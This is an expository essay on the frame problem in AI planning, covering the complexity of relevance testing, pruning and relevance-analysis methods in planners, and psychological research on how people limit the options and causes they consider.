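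*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that a program can decide whether a plan exists using little memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks whether $N/2$ steps are enough to reach it and another $N/2$ enough to finish. It splits each half in the same way until it gets down to single actions. With 100 facts, a plan could have more than $10^{30}$ steps, but the program only has to go about 100 splits deep and remember a few states at each level, which takes a few kilobytes. Trying every halfway state at every level, however, would take far too long to be practical. Bylander also showed how to translate any computation that uses a limited amount of memory into a planning task, with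 an action for each step the computer could take. A fast general planner could therefore solve all such problems quickly.

One half of the proof of Theorem 1 shows that testing for irrelevance is no harder than planning, because two questions about whether a plan exists are always enough. To test whether painting the walls is solution-irrelevant, we check whether the wagon task has a plan, and then whether it still has one with painting deleted. It has a plan in both cases, so painting is solution-irrelevant. With lifting deleted instead, the task has no plan, so lifting is relevant.

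One can test whether an action is completely irrelevant by changing the task so that every plan has to include it. For painting, one can add a fact, "the robot has painted", which only painting makes true, and put it in the goal. The changed task still has a plan, so some plan for the original task includes painting. The same change for pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard leaves a task with no plan, so that action is completely irrelevant.

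The other half shows that deciding whether an action is solution-irrelevant is no easier than deciding whether a planning task has a plan. Any planning task can be given a button that the robot can press at any time, and a goal that also requires the robot to have pressed it. Pressing the button is then solution-irrelevant exactly when the original task has no plan. If the original task has a plan, the new one does too, but deleting the button action would leave it with none, so the button is relevant. If the original task has no plan, the new one has none with or without the button action, so the button is irrelevant.

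In the wagon task, the button is relevant, but it would become irrelevant if the designers forgot to give the robot the ability to lift the bomb. So even though the button has nothing to do with bombs or wagons, we can't tell whether it is irrelevant without determining whether the robot can save its battery. A fast test for solution irrelevance would quickly determine, for any task, whether the robot can achieve its goal.

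The proof for complete irrelevance works by testing each of the original actions in turn. If any action is not completely irrelevant, it appears in some plan, so a plan exists. If all of them are completely irrelevant, the only possible plan is to do nothing, and it's easy to check whether the goal is already true. In the wagon task, testing painting alone would show whether a plan exists, because painting is part of some plan if the robot can save the battery and completely irrelevant if it can't.

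### One plan against all plans

A procedure that always correctly answers whether an action is relevant also identifies the irrelevant actions, because a "no" means the action is irrelevant. If three of a task's 1,000 actions are relevant, finding those three also shows that the other 997 are not. Listing the three instead of the 997 only reduces how much the robot has to write down, and R2D1 listed the irrelevant ones.

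But deciding a question is different from proving the answer to someone else, and irrelevance can be harder to prove than relevance. We can prove that lifting the bomb is part of some plan by producing the three-step plan. Anyone can check that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. Proving that pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard is part of no plan requires establishing something about every possible plan.

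In complexity theory, a question is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every no answer has one. Suppose we consider only plans of at most $k$ steps, where $k$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the task. Then "Does some plan use this action?" is in NP, because a plan that uses the action proves that the answer is yes. The same plan would prove that the answer to "Is this action in no plan?" is no, so that question is in coNP.

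Irrelevance also sometimes has a short proof. For example, if an action takes the bomb out of the room and nothing can bring it back, the planner can rule that action out. Whether irrelevance always has a short proof is, in effect, the question of whether NP equals coNP. Nobody has settled that question, though most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no.

Bylander describes a kind of task where the length limit follows from what the actions can do. Actions can make facts true but never false, so each useful step must make at least one new fact true, and a task with twenty facts never needs more than twenty steps. Finding a plan is still NP-complete, because making one fact true can block an action that needs it to be false.

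Theorem 1 can classify relevance and irrelevance as equally hard when plan length is unlimited, for two reasons. First, a plan can be too long to serve as a short proof of relevance. Solving the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks, for example, takes about a million moves. Second, if a computer can answer a question with limited memory, it can answer the opposite question with the same amount of memory.

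Whether relevance or irrelevance is harder to prove also depends on the definition. Showing that painting is solution-irrelevant takes only one plan that leaves it out. The three-step plan does this for painting, and it would do the same for 10,000 other unused actions. Relevance is now the claim about all plans, since showing that the robot needs to lift the bomb means ruling out every plan in which it doesn't. But this easy proof of irrelevance doesn't help R2D1, because a robot that already has a plan doesn't need to know which actions it could have ignored while looking for one.

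### Plans with pointless steps

The only reason painting is not completely irrelevant is that a robot can paint the walls on its way to the battery, or unlock the door twice, and its plan will still work. A robot can add almost any harmless action to a valid plan in this way, so hardly any harmless action is irrelevant under a definition that counts every valid plan.

In the 1997 paper, Nebel and colleagues write that anything goal-irrelevant is also completely irrelevant, but this is true only if plans with pointless steps don't count. The painting action in the wagon task makes no fact true, so working back from the goal never reaches it, yet it appears in a valid four-step plan. This error doesn't affect the argument that a fast irrelevance test would give a fast planner.

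The obvious fix is to consider only minimal plans, which *RIFO Revisited* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) defines as plans that stop working if any single action is left out. The plan that includes painting isn't minimal, because the robot can skip the painting. Painting is therefore irrelevant, as we would expect.

A plan can still contain pairs of pointless steps after this repair. In the version where the walls must be white at the end, the robot could unlock the door, paint the walls red, paint them white again, lift the bomb and pull the wagon out. Removing only the white coat would leave the walls red, and removing only the red coat would make the white coat impossible, because it requires red walls. But both coats can be removed together. *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?* calls a plan well-justified if no single action can be removed, and perfectly justified if no set of actions can.

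The stricter standard is computationally hard to apply. Fink and Yang, in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, showed that removing all the useless actions from a plan is NP-complete. For a plan of fifty steps, checking single actions takes fifty trials, while checking every possible group would take more than $10^{15}$. The stricter standard also makes relevance harder to prove, because producing a plan that uses the action is no longer enough. One must also show that no group of steps in that plan is dispensable.

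Redundant actions are also common in practice. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* reports that half of the actions in one planner's solutions to a set of data-network problems were redundant, as were 55 per cent of those in another planner's solutions to a set of hiking problems. These are extreme cases, but they show that an action's presence in a working plan is weak evidence that the plan needs it.

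Another possibility is to count an action as relevant only if it appears in a shortest plan, since such a plan can't contain any pointless steps. Haslum, Helmert and Jonsson, in *Safe, Strong and Tractable Relevance Analysis for Planning* (2013), suggest that these actions are in a sense the minimal relevant set. But to know that a plan is the shortest, one has to know that every shorter sequence fails. They add that what is relevant can change while the planner is making decisions. Once the robot has decided to lift the bomb by hand, for example, it no longer matters whether the crane has power.

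Finding irrelevant actions can remain hard even when the planning problem is simplified. Hoffmann and Nebel considered a relaxed version of planning in which actions never make anything false. They called an action irrelevant if it appears in no shortest relaxed plan from any state that the robot could really reach. Deciding whether an action is irrelevant in this sense is still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as planning in general.

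The proof resembles the trick with the button. In the robot example, it would add an action that becomes possible only after the robot has saved its battery. This action undoes everything, and the robot can then reach the goal again only by ringing a bell. The bell is relevant exactly when the robot can save its battery, so deciding whether it is relevant requires solving the original task.

### How far these results reach

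A computer can still quickly find that painting is useless in the wagon task, because it has only 256 states to check. Theorem 1, like Bylander's result, concerns only the worst case. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) notes that planners can solve large problems efficiently despite Bylander's result, often with redundant actions in their plans. A test can also be fast if it is allowed to miss some irrelevant items or to make mistakes, and the planners in the next section use both kinds of test.

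Bylander also argues that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so a theory that requires them can't explain intelligence. People dismiss the colour of the walls at once, so they can't be running an exact test that works for every possible task. They must be using a method that is fast and usually right, which is all Dennett asks of a robot.

Theorem 1 also assumes that someone has already written down every fact, and every action with all its effects. A robot in a real corridor has no such list. The theorem covers only the work of sorting a finite list, not the work of deciding what should be on it, so it doesn't show that the robot's problem is even harder.

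Finally, all three arguments are about a system that considers irrelevant items and classifies them, and some systems never consider them at all. Minsky describes an example from the programming language PLANNER. The program makes a limited attempt to prove that a car is coming, rather than trying to prove that none is, and crosses the road if the attempt fails. It never labels unseen cars as irrelevant, because it never considers them. Similarly, a planner that generates only a few options and chooses among them doesn't have to classify the rest.

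This kind of ignoring takes no computation, and R1 could already do it. But R1 ignored where the bomb would go just as it ignored the colour of the walls, and nothing in its design could have enabled it to tell which omission mattered.

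## Working backwards from the goal: relevance analysis in planners

R1 couldn't tell that the bomb's position mattered and the colour of the walls didn't, although the goal and the action descriptions contained some of the information it needed. An exact test of relevance is as hard as planning itself, so planners use quick tests, such as working back from the goal. Some of these tests keep irrelevant information, and others occasionally delete something the plan needs.

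### Marking back from the goal

Allen, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Planning Tasks with Fact-Level Relevance Analysis*, write the backward test as a loop. The program marks the goal facts, then every action that makes a marked fact true, then the preconditions of those actions, and repeats until a round marks nothing new. If $F_0$ is the goal and $A_0$ is empty, round $i$ computes:

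$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cup \{a : \mathit{eff}(a) \cap F_{i-1} \neq \varnothing\} \qquad F_i = F_{i-1} \cup \bigcup_{a \in A_i} \mathit{pre}(a)$$

Here $\mathit{eff}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ brings about and $\mathit{pre}(a)$ is the set it requires. "The bomb is off the wagon" counts as a fact in its own right, alongside "the bomb is on the wagon". In the wagon task, the loop runs like this:

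| Round | Newly marked actions | Newly marked facts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | battery is outside; bomb is in the room |
| 1 | pull the wagon out, bomb aboard; pull the wagon out, bomb off | door is unlocked; wagon is in the room; battery is on the wagon; bomb is on the wagon; bomb is off the wagon |
| 2 | unlock the door; lift the bomb off the wagon | robot holds the key |
| 3 | none | none |

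The loop never reaches painting, so the planner can delete that action and ignore the colour of the walls. But the loop keeps the action of pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard, which no valid plan can include, because that action gets the battery outside and the loop doesn't take into account what an action ruins.

The test is weak, but it requires little computation. Every round except the last marks something new, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of facts and actions, not with the number of states.

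Discarding the unmarked actions is also safe: if the task has a plan, at least one best plan survives. Suppose a plan with no pointless steps contained unmarked actions, and consider the last of them. It must supply something that the goal or a later action needs. But the loop has marked the goal, all the later actions and their preconditions, so it would have marked this action too. The plan therefore can't contain an unmarked action.

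### Facts, causal links and merged actions

Fast Downward, a 2006 planner that many later planners build on, runs a coarser version of this test before it searches. It marks variables instead of facts. A variable is a feature with several possible values, such as the state of the door, and each value is a separate fact. Once Fast Downward has marked the state of the door, it keeps every action that changes that state. If the robot could also lock the door, Fast Downward would keep the locking action, although nothing in the task requires a locked door. Allen and colleagues mark only the values that something requires, so they can delete the locking action.

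Their next refinement uses the initial state. In a simplified version of Minecraft that they wrote, an agent that already has a stone pickaxe has to make shears. Shears require iron, and mining iron requires the pickaxe. The basic loop would go on to mark crafting a stone pickaxe and every step leading up to it, back to chopping down trees. But the agent already has the pickaxe, and neither mining iron nor making shears takes it away. Allen and colleagues call such a fact causally linked to the initial state, and their refined loop doesn't mark ways of achieving it. If a later round marks an action that would take the pickaxe away, the fact is no longer causally linked, and the loop marks the ways of getting another pickaxe.

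Causal links also handle the robot that could paint the white walls red and then white again. Nebel and colleagues saw no obvious general test for this kind of case. The walls start white and must end white, and no marked action changes their colour, so the refined loop marks neither painting action.

The last refinement merges actions. Suppose the agent's tribe needs food and the agent isn't hungry. It can gather food, which requires it to be hungry, or hunt, which requires nothing and takes the same effort. The loop would otherwise mark gathering, then being hungry, then waiting, because waiting makes the agent hungry. But gathering and hunting have the same effect on everything marked so far, so the program can treat them as one action that is possible whether or not the agent is hungry. The merged action has no precondition, so the program never marks hunger and can delete waiting.

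After merging, the agent can no longer wait and then gather, but it can still hunt, which takes one step instead of two. Allen and colleagues prove that merging always preserves the shortest of the optimal plans, though it may remove longer plans that contain no pointless steps.

One deletion can make another possible. If the program deletes the only action that supplies some fact, any actions that require that fact become impossible, and a forward pass from the initial state will find them. Another backward pass may then find more actions to delete. Allen and colleagues constructed an example with ten actions. Marking variables keeps all ten, marking facts keeps nine, causal links reduce them to six, and merging reduces them to five. A forward pass then leaves three, and repeating the whole cycle leaves one, which solves the task.

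### What pruning saves

Allen and colleagues tested their methods on 80 tasks from their Minecraft world and on tasks from 65 domains of the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs. A domain is a family of tasks that share the same kinds of action. The planner had 30 minutes to search each competition task and five minutes for each Minecraft task.

| | Fast Downward's own analysis | Marking facts | With causal links | With merging as well |
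|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions left, competition tasks | 16,699,722 | 16,141,206 | 16,128,063 | 16,128,035 |
| Competition tasks solved | 982 | 990 | 989 | 988 |
| Actions left, Minecraft with 20 agents | 32,349 | 20,449 | 20,449 | 120 |
| Minecraft tasks solved, out of 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

On the competition tasks, marking facts instead of variables removes about 3 per cent more actions and lets the planner solve eight more tasks. In 45 of the 65 domains, it removes no actions beyond those Fast Downward already removes. In the other 20, it removes about 12 per cent more actions, and total search time falls from 18,634 seconds to 13,263.

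On the Minecraft tasks, the full method removed up to 99 per cent of the actions. With two agents, Fast Downward took 54 seconds on average and the full method took a hundredth of a second. All 50 extra tasks it solved depended on merging. Marking facts and using causal links removed more than a third of the actions in the larger tasks, but solved no tasks that Fast Downward couldn't.

The gains differ so much mainly because the tasks contain different amounts of irrelevant material. Hill, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MinePlanner* that people who write planning tasks usually include only what the solution needs, which leaves little to remove. The Minecraft tasks include ways to make cakes, candles and beds whatever the goal is, and they offer several routes to the same result, which merging exploits. Allen and colleagues designed this world to show off their method, so the figure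 of 99 per cent reflects how much irrelevance they put in as well as how well the method finds it. Still, a robot that does a hundred different jobs needs a description that covers all of them, and most of that description would be irrelevant to any one job, so its tasks would look more like the Minecraft ones.

The stronger variants can also take more time than they save. In the 20 domains where the finer analysis helps, pruning by marking facts took 532 seconds in total, hardly more than the 517 seconds for marking variables. Causal links raised the total to 600 seconds. Merging raised it to 3,893 seconds but removed only 28 more actions than causal links did, out of four million. Repeated forward and backward passes took the total to 5,069 seconds and removed over 100,000 more actions, but the planner then solved three fewer tasks than with fact marking alone. In the Minecraft world, however,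 merging took only about half a second even on the largest tasks.

Pruning also can't help when the relevant part of a task is hard. With 25 agents, the full method reduced 62,938 actions to 150, but the planner still solved none of the ten tasks within five minutes.

### Removing detours

Ideally, a planner's relevance test would be safe, fast, and strong enough to find most of what is irrelevant. Haslum and colleagues observe that these aims conflict. They consider plain backward marking "too weak to have any significant effect in most problems" and look for detours instead.

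Suppose a task involves delivering a parcel. The method draws a map of the parcel's possible locations, with an arrow for each action that moves it from one to another. If the parcel can go straight from A to B, a plan never needs to send it through C, provided that the direct route is no longer than the detour and requires nothing extra. An action that appears only on such detours is irrelevant. Backward marking would still keep it, because moving the parcel from C to B brings it to B, and moving it from A to C makes that move possible.

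Comparing every route with every other takes too long. If ten places all have direct connections to each other, any two of them are joined by 109,601 routes that visit no place twice. A program that checked each route individually ran out of time on 54 per cent of the test tasks. Haslum and colleagues instead group similar routes and compare the groups, which misses some detours but takes only polynomial time.

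In three of the four domains tested, the analysis usually removed more than half of the actions. The planner solved 9.9 per cent more tasks, and total time fell by 64 per cent on tasks it could solve with or without the analysis. The exact version solved no more tasks than the approximate one, so missing the detours did little harm here.

But the method assumes that each action changes only one variable. If an action has side effects, the program can replace it only with an action whose side effects match, and they seldom do. Haslum and colleagues had to reformulate three of their four domains to meet this condition. The wagon task doesn't meet it either, since pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard changes the positions of the battery, the wagon and the bomb.

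### Listing everything before deleting anything

*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier method that also uses causal links and merging, and that can handle tasks involving numbers. Its running example is a playroom where an agent can frighten a monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, but only while music is playing. The button that starts the music works only when the lights are on. The lights and the button matter if the music is off at the start, but the agent can ignore both if the music is already playing. Whether a fact is relevant to a goal can therefore depend on the starting state.

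In a Minecraft task where the agent has to make a blue bed, scoping reduced roughly $10^{135}$ states to $10^{28}$, which cut the total time from 3,450 seconds to 212, including about four seconds for scoping itself. The results on competition tasks need more careful interpretation, because Kumar and colleagues thought those tasks contained too little irrelevance to show a difference and added some to twelve of them. In a domain they left unchanged, scoping removed nothing. Even with the additions, one delivery task took 13.4 seconds with scoping and 10.6 without.

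Hill and colleagues then tried scoping on a harder set of Minecraft tasks, in which nobody had simplified the world beforehand. Their *MinePlanner* has 15 kinds of task, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard versions mostly take place in something like a real village. In one of them, the agent only has to pick up a log. A human player did it in five steps, but the world contains 1,071 objects besides the ground, and neither of the two main planners tested began searching for a plan.

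Both failed at grounding, the stage where a planner turns each general action into a list of specific ones. "Break a block" becomes a separate action for every combination of block, position the agent could break it from, and number of blocks it might already be carrying. On the easiest task, walking across an empty field, Fast Downward spent almost 30 seconds preparing the list and nine thousandths of a second finding the plan. In larger worlds, it ran out of memory before finishing the list, on a machine with 250 gigabytes. Together, the two planners solved five of the 45 tasks, all easy.

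Scoping should help with a village full of irrelevant objects, but it needs the full list of specific actions before it can decide which to delete. Hill and colleagues therefore couldn't run it on the hard tasks, only on easy and medium tasks for which the second planner had listed the actions but found no plan. Scoping removed about a thousand specific actions per task but no objects, and planning took as long as before.

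R2D1 had the same trouble, since it could dismiss an implication only after deriving it. Backward marking takes far less computation than R2D1's procedure because it goes through a list of actions, not everything that might follow from them. But in a world with thousands of objects, even the list of actions is too long to write down, so a program has to decide what to leave out while the task is still in its short, general form. *MinePlanner* also tests a planner that skips grounding altogether, but that planner ran out of memory during the search instead.

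### Pruning by guesswork

A program can delete much more if it is allowed to be wrong sometimes. In their 1997 paper, Nebel and colleagues also proposed a heuristic that guesses which initial facts a plan will use. It works back from the goal and records, for each fact it reaches, which sets of initial facts would be enough to produce it. It then keeps a smallest set that covers the whole goal.

Suppose the robot could lift the bomb by hand, or with a crane that needs power and a free hook. Lifting by hand relies on fewer initial facts, so the heuristic would keep that method and delete the crane. Finding the smallest set of initial facts is NP-hard, so the program stores only the ten smallest sets it has found at each point.

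The heuristic could make planning much faster. Drew McDermott had devised the Manhattan world, a grid of streets, as a test for planners. Graphplan, the fastest planner of the time, ran on it for 24 hours and then ran out of memory. After the program spent 14 seconds using the heuristic to delete facts, Graphplan found a 40-step plan in 12 seconds. McDermott had believed the shortest possible plan took 43 steps.

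On other tasks the heuristic deleted things the plan needed. In a set of tasks about moving cargo by rocket, it removed one of the rockets, which made the tasks impossible. While working backwards, it ignores everything that actions use up or undo, so one rocket can seem to be enough. In a route-finding domain, the task described each two-way road as a pair of one-way roads. The heuristic often kept only one direction, but the real plan required returning by the same road.

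Keeping a single smallest set and only the actions it supports worked for 55 per cent of the examples. Keeping every smallest set raised this to 86 per cent. Nebel and colleagues suggest trying the most drastic deletion first, since Graphplan usually detects quickly that too much is missing. If that fails, the planner tries milder deletions and finally the original task, so a wrong guess only delays the solution.

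But four years later, Hoffmann and Nebel found that on most of their test tasks the heuristic took longer to run than a newer planner, FF, needed to solve the whole task. They used pruning only to speed up the estimates of remaining distance that guide FF's search, and left the task unchanged.

Guesses can also come from experience. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, trained a neural network to score every object in a task between 0 and 1 for how likely a plan is to need it. For a household robot boiling potatoes, the network should give high scores to the potatoes and the pot, and low scores to hundreds of other things. The planner first considers only the objects with high scores. Since the program chooses objects before grounding, it does not have to list the actions that involve the others. *Semantic Partial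 Grounding* uses language models to drop objects, actions and predicates before grounding.

To get training examples, Silver and colleagues took fewer than 50 small tasks and removed one object at a time, leaving it out if the planner could still solve the task. They labeled the remaining objects as important. The network learned from these labels and then scored objects in tasks with many more objects. Scoring each object separately is fast, but identical eggs get identical scores, so the planner considers all of them or none, even if it needs only three.

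In one illustration, a robot has to stack block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. The planner first considers only B and D, and fails. The program then lowers the threshold, which brings in A, and the planner succeeds without ever considering block C. If the program keeps lowering the threshold, it eventually includes every object, so it can't permanently lose a solution the planner could have found.

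The program also checks each plan against the full task, because leaving out an object can cause two kinds of failure. If the program leaves out the key to a locked door, the planner finds no plan. If it leaves out an obstacle, the planner finds a plan that doesn't work, and only the check reveals this.

Retrying can use up the time that pruning was meant to save, because a planner may take a long time to find that a reduced task has no solution. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation*, addressed this in mazes where a robot must push heavy boxes and carry light ones. Their program, Flax, spends only a short time planning with the neural network's selection. If that fails, Flax solves a simpler version of the whole maze, without the light boxes, and adds every object and position used in this rough plan to the selection. It then adds any box that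 stands on a selected position, and the position of any selected box.

Across all the mazes, a plain planner succeeded 58 per cent of the time, Silver and colleagues' method 72 per cent and Flax 87 per cent. But the plain planner did best on the easy mazes, solving every one, while both pruning methods missed some. On the hardest mazes, the plain planner solved none, Silver and colleagues' method about half and Flax about two thirds. So guessing what is relevant is worth the risk only when the full task is too large to solve in the time available.

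Flax also depends on knowledge its designers supplied. They decided that a maze without light boxes is a useful simplification, and they wrote the rule about boxes and positions. Du and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of such simplifications to future work.

### A goal that doesn't mention the bomb

Every method in this section takes the goal as given. A designer thinking about batteries could easily have written only the first part of the wagon task's goal, that the battery is outside, and left out the part about the bomb.

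With this shorter goal, a program that marks facts still keeps the action of lifting the bomb, because one of the two ways of pulling the wagon requires the bomb to be off it. But nothing now requires the bomb to be in the room, so the program deletes that fact, and with it the only record that pulling the wagon can move the bomb.

The program merges the two ways of pulling the wagon, because they now have the same effects on everything marked. One requires the bomb to be on the wagon and the other requires it to be off, so the merged action requires neither. Lifting is no longer needed, and the program deletes it. A forward pass then shows that nothing can take the bomb off the wagon, so the program also deletes pulling the wagon with the bomb off. The two actions left are unlocking the door and pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard. The pruned task has eight states instead of 256,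 and its only sensible plan is to do both, which is the plan that destroyed R1.

The program is correct by its own standard, because safe pruning preserves a best plan for the goal as written. For "the battery is outside", that plan is to unlock the door and pull. The more thorough variants are worse for the robot here, since plain fact marking would still have let it lift the bomb down.

If the designer restores the second part of the goal, the two ways of pulling differ in a marked fact, so the program can't merge them. It then marks both positions of the bomb, and lifting becomes relevant again. Instead of mentioning the bomb in the goal, the designer could require the battery to be intact and add to the description of pulling the wagon that taking the bomb along destroys the battery. The program would then work back from the battery to the bomb by itself. This lets one person describe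 bombs once and another set goals later without thinking about them. But the first person still has to know what bombs do to batteries, and the second has to say that the battery should survive.

The safeguards against bad guesses don't solve this problem either. Silver and colleagues check each plan against the full task, but the full task has the same short goal, so R1's plan would pass. With a rule like the one in Flax, which keeps whatever stands on something relevant, the planner would consider the bomb again, but the shortest plan would still take the bomb out of the room with the battery.

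## Considering a few possibilities and stopping in time

Someone deciding what to cook for dinner thinks of a few dishes and picks one, without going through every dish in existence to cross out the unsuitable ones. A planner that worked this way would avoid most of R2D1's labelling. But it would depend heavily on the process that produces the candidates, and it would still need a way to determine when it had considered them for long enough.

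### Which options come to mind

When people generate options, they think of only a few of the things they could do, which psychologists call the consideration set. A full list would include standing on your head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight, as Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013).

Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that habit produces this set. People remember roughly how good each option has been on average in the past. Recalling this "cached" value takes almost no effort, but the value doesn't reflect tonight's circumstances. Steak has usually been a good dinner, but tonight's guest is vegetarian, and taking that into account requires some thought. On this account, cached values determine which options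 come to mind, and people then work out the current value of only those few.

Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out one action's current value takes one unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but has time to carry it out only once. An agent that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times, though often badly. An agent that evaluates the five actions with the highest cached values needs 30 units to choose an action and carry it out, so it can act 34 times. The best number to evaluate was between 2 and 12, except when cached values matched current values perfectly, in which case it was best to evaluate none. Choosing candidates at random did much worse than choosing them by cached value. With only 20 possible actions, each slow to carry out, evaluating all of them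 did nearly as well as evaluating a few.

The simulation treats looking up a cached value as free. If each lookup took a hundredth of a unit, going through all 1,000 would add ten units to every choice, and the agent with five candidates could act only 25 times. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, describe a way around this. In their model, the chance of drawing option $i$ depends on its past value $Q_i$:

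$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the draw favours good options. With $\beta = 0.5$, an option that has been worth 8 is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one that has been worth 2. To draw a whole set, the agent generates a random number for each option, divides it by that option's probability, and keeps the options with the lowest results. A brain or a computer with many parts working in parallel could do this for every option at once. The agent doesn't evaluate the other 990 or so options, but it needs a stored value for each, and it has none for an action it has never tried.

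The method also works only in a fairly stable world. When past and current values correlated at 0.75, simulated agents that considered ten options out of 1,000 earned almost twice as much as agents that relied on past value alone. When the correlation was zero, both kinds of agent did badly.

### Testing the idea on people

To test whether people work this way, Morris and colleagues needed situations where an option's current value differed from its usual value. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish they had thought of. In general, they liked 66 per cent of these dishes more than average and 13 per cent less. The dishes suited the dentist's rules much less well, with 49 per cent rated above the midpoint for suitability and 33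 per cent below. But of the dishes people chose, 85 per cent were above that midpoint and only 3 per cent below. General liking influenced which dishes people thought of, but they chose among those dishes by suitability.

In a further experiment, Morris and colleagues found that how much people liked a dish was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

In other experiments, participants learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). Participants were told that the points no longer mattered, but months that had earned more points still came to mind slightly more often. The points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those that came to mind. The effect on what came to mind did not appear when months took points away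 instead of earning them.

Phillips and colleagues also found that past value has a modest effect on which options come to mind. They taught people point values for 14 nouns and then asked them questions such as which noun has the most vertical lines in its letters. The model that best fitted the answers of the 205 people they analysed was one in which past value affects which words people consider. But past value carried only 17 per cent of the weight on average, and less than 10 per cent for about half of the participants. The rest came from the words' value in the current question, which people could probably judge roughly from cues such as length.

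The habit is hard to reverse. When Morris and colleagues asked people which meal they would *least* want someone to cook for them, dishes they liked kept coming to mind, more than six times as often as disliked dishes did for people asked which meal they would most want. This is worrying for anyone hoping to build a robot that works this way, because R1 needed to think of something bad. A process that brings up what has usually worked would produce the idea of pulling the wagon, but it would produce the idea of lifting the bomb down only if lifting things off wagons had worked before.

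Similar limits appear when people judge what is possible. TheScienceBreaker's *by default people treat immoral actions as impossible* describes studies in which participants read about people with a problem, such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport, and judged what those people could do. Half had to answer within a second and a half, and the rest had as long as they liked. The quick answers were meant to show which possibilities people leave out by default, and these included immoral actions. Phillips, Morris and Cushman reviewed this and related research in *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019), and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They think this is because people use the same mechanism to make decisions, and such actions are usually the ones worth considering then.

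### Simplifying the task itself

A planner has to choose which consequences to consider as well as which actions. R1 considered only one way of getting the battery out, and it still failed to work out where the bomb would go.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a construal. A construal includes some of the task's cause-and-effect relationships and leaves out the others. For example, someone moving a coffee table might consider that pulling the table moves it, but not that stepping backwards will bring them up against the couch. Their plan looks fine to them until they trip over the couch. A good construal is therefore one that leads to a plan that works in the real room, while containing as little as possible:

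$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

VOR is the value of the representation. $\pi_c$ is the plan that looks best according to construal $c$, and $U(\pi_c)$ measures how well that plan does in the real task. $C(c)$ is the mental effort of thinking with the construal, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of relationships it includes.

Suppose that saving the battery is worth 10 to the robot and that each relationship it considers costs 1:

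| Relationships considered | Resulting plan | Battery | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking opens the door; pulling the wagon moves the battery | unlock, pull | destroyed | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| These two, and pulling moves a bomb that is aboard | no plan found | destroyed | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| The first two, and lifting takes the bomb off the wagon | unlock, pull | destroyed | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| All four | unlock, lift, pull | saved | 10 − 4 = 6 |
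| All four, plus the turning of the wheels and the effect of paint on the walls | unlock, lift, pull | saved | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The best construal correctly includes the bomb and leaves out the wheels and the paint, but the second and third rows show that it may be hard to find. Adding either of the missing relationships alone to R1's construal makes it worse, and only adding both makes it better. A planner that improved its construal one relationship at a time would therefore stop at R1's.

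Ho and colleagues tested whether people's construals resemble the best ones. In one experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth considering according to the formula.

People might notice an obstacle just because they pass close to it, so Ho and colleagues designed other mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The formula again predicted which obstacles they remembered. To test whether looking at a maze or moving through it could explain this, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along a route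 someone else had taken. The formula still helped explain the planners' memories after allowing for what these two groups remembered. In another version, where people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, they tended to uncover the ones the formula picks out.

This is good evidence that people leave irrelevant obstacles out of their planning in small mazes where everything is visible, but few tasks are that simple. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach beyond such mazes and gives an example from driving, in which the theory predicts that a driver will attend only to the two cars on the road.

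### Ignoring possible causes

People also have to decide what to consider when they want to know something rather than do something. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask how someone who knows about a vast number of causes picks out the few to use for a given question. They imagine a full model $P$ of everything the person knows, and look for a smaller model $P^*$ that answers the question almost as well:

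$$\tilde{P} = \arg\min_{P^*} \big[\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel P^*) + c(P^*)\big]$$

$\mathrm{KL}$ is a standard measure, in bits, of how much information the smaller model's answer loses, and $c$ is the effort of using that model. If the person's observations make a cause uninformative, dropping it saves effort without losing information. The cases where dropping a cause does lose information are more interesting.

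Today's weather depends to some extent on the entire past, so a complete model of it would be infinite. In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, air pressure is either high or low and has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one day to the next, and the sky is a fairly reliable sign of the pressure. If the model is penalized a fiftieth of a bit for each additional day it includes, the best model looks back only one to three days, depending on how quickly the weather changes, and a person could manage a model of that size.

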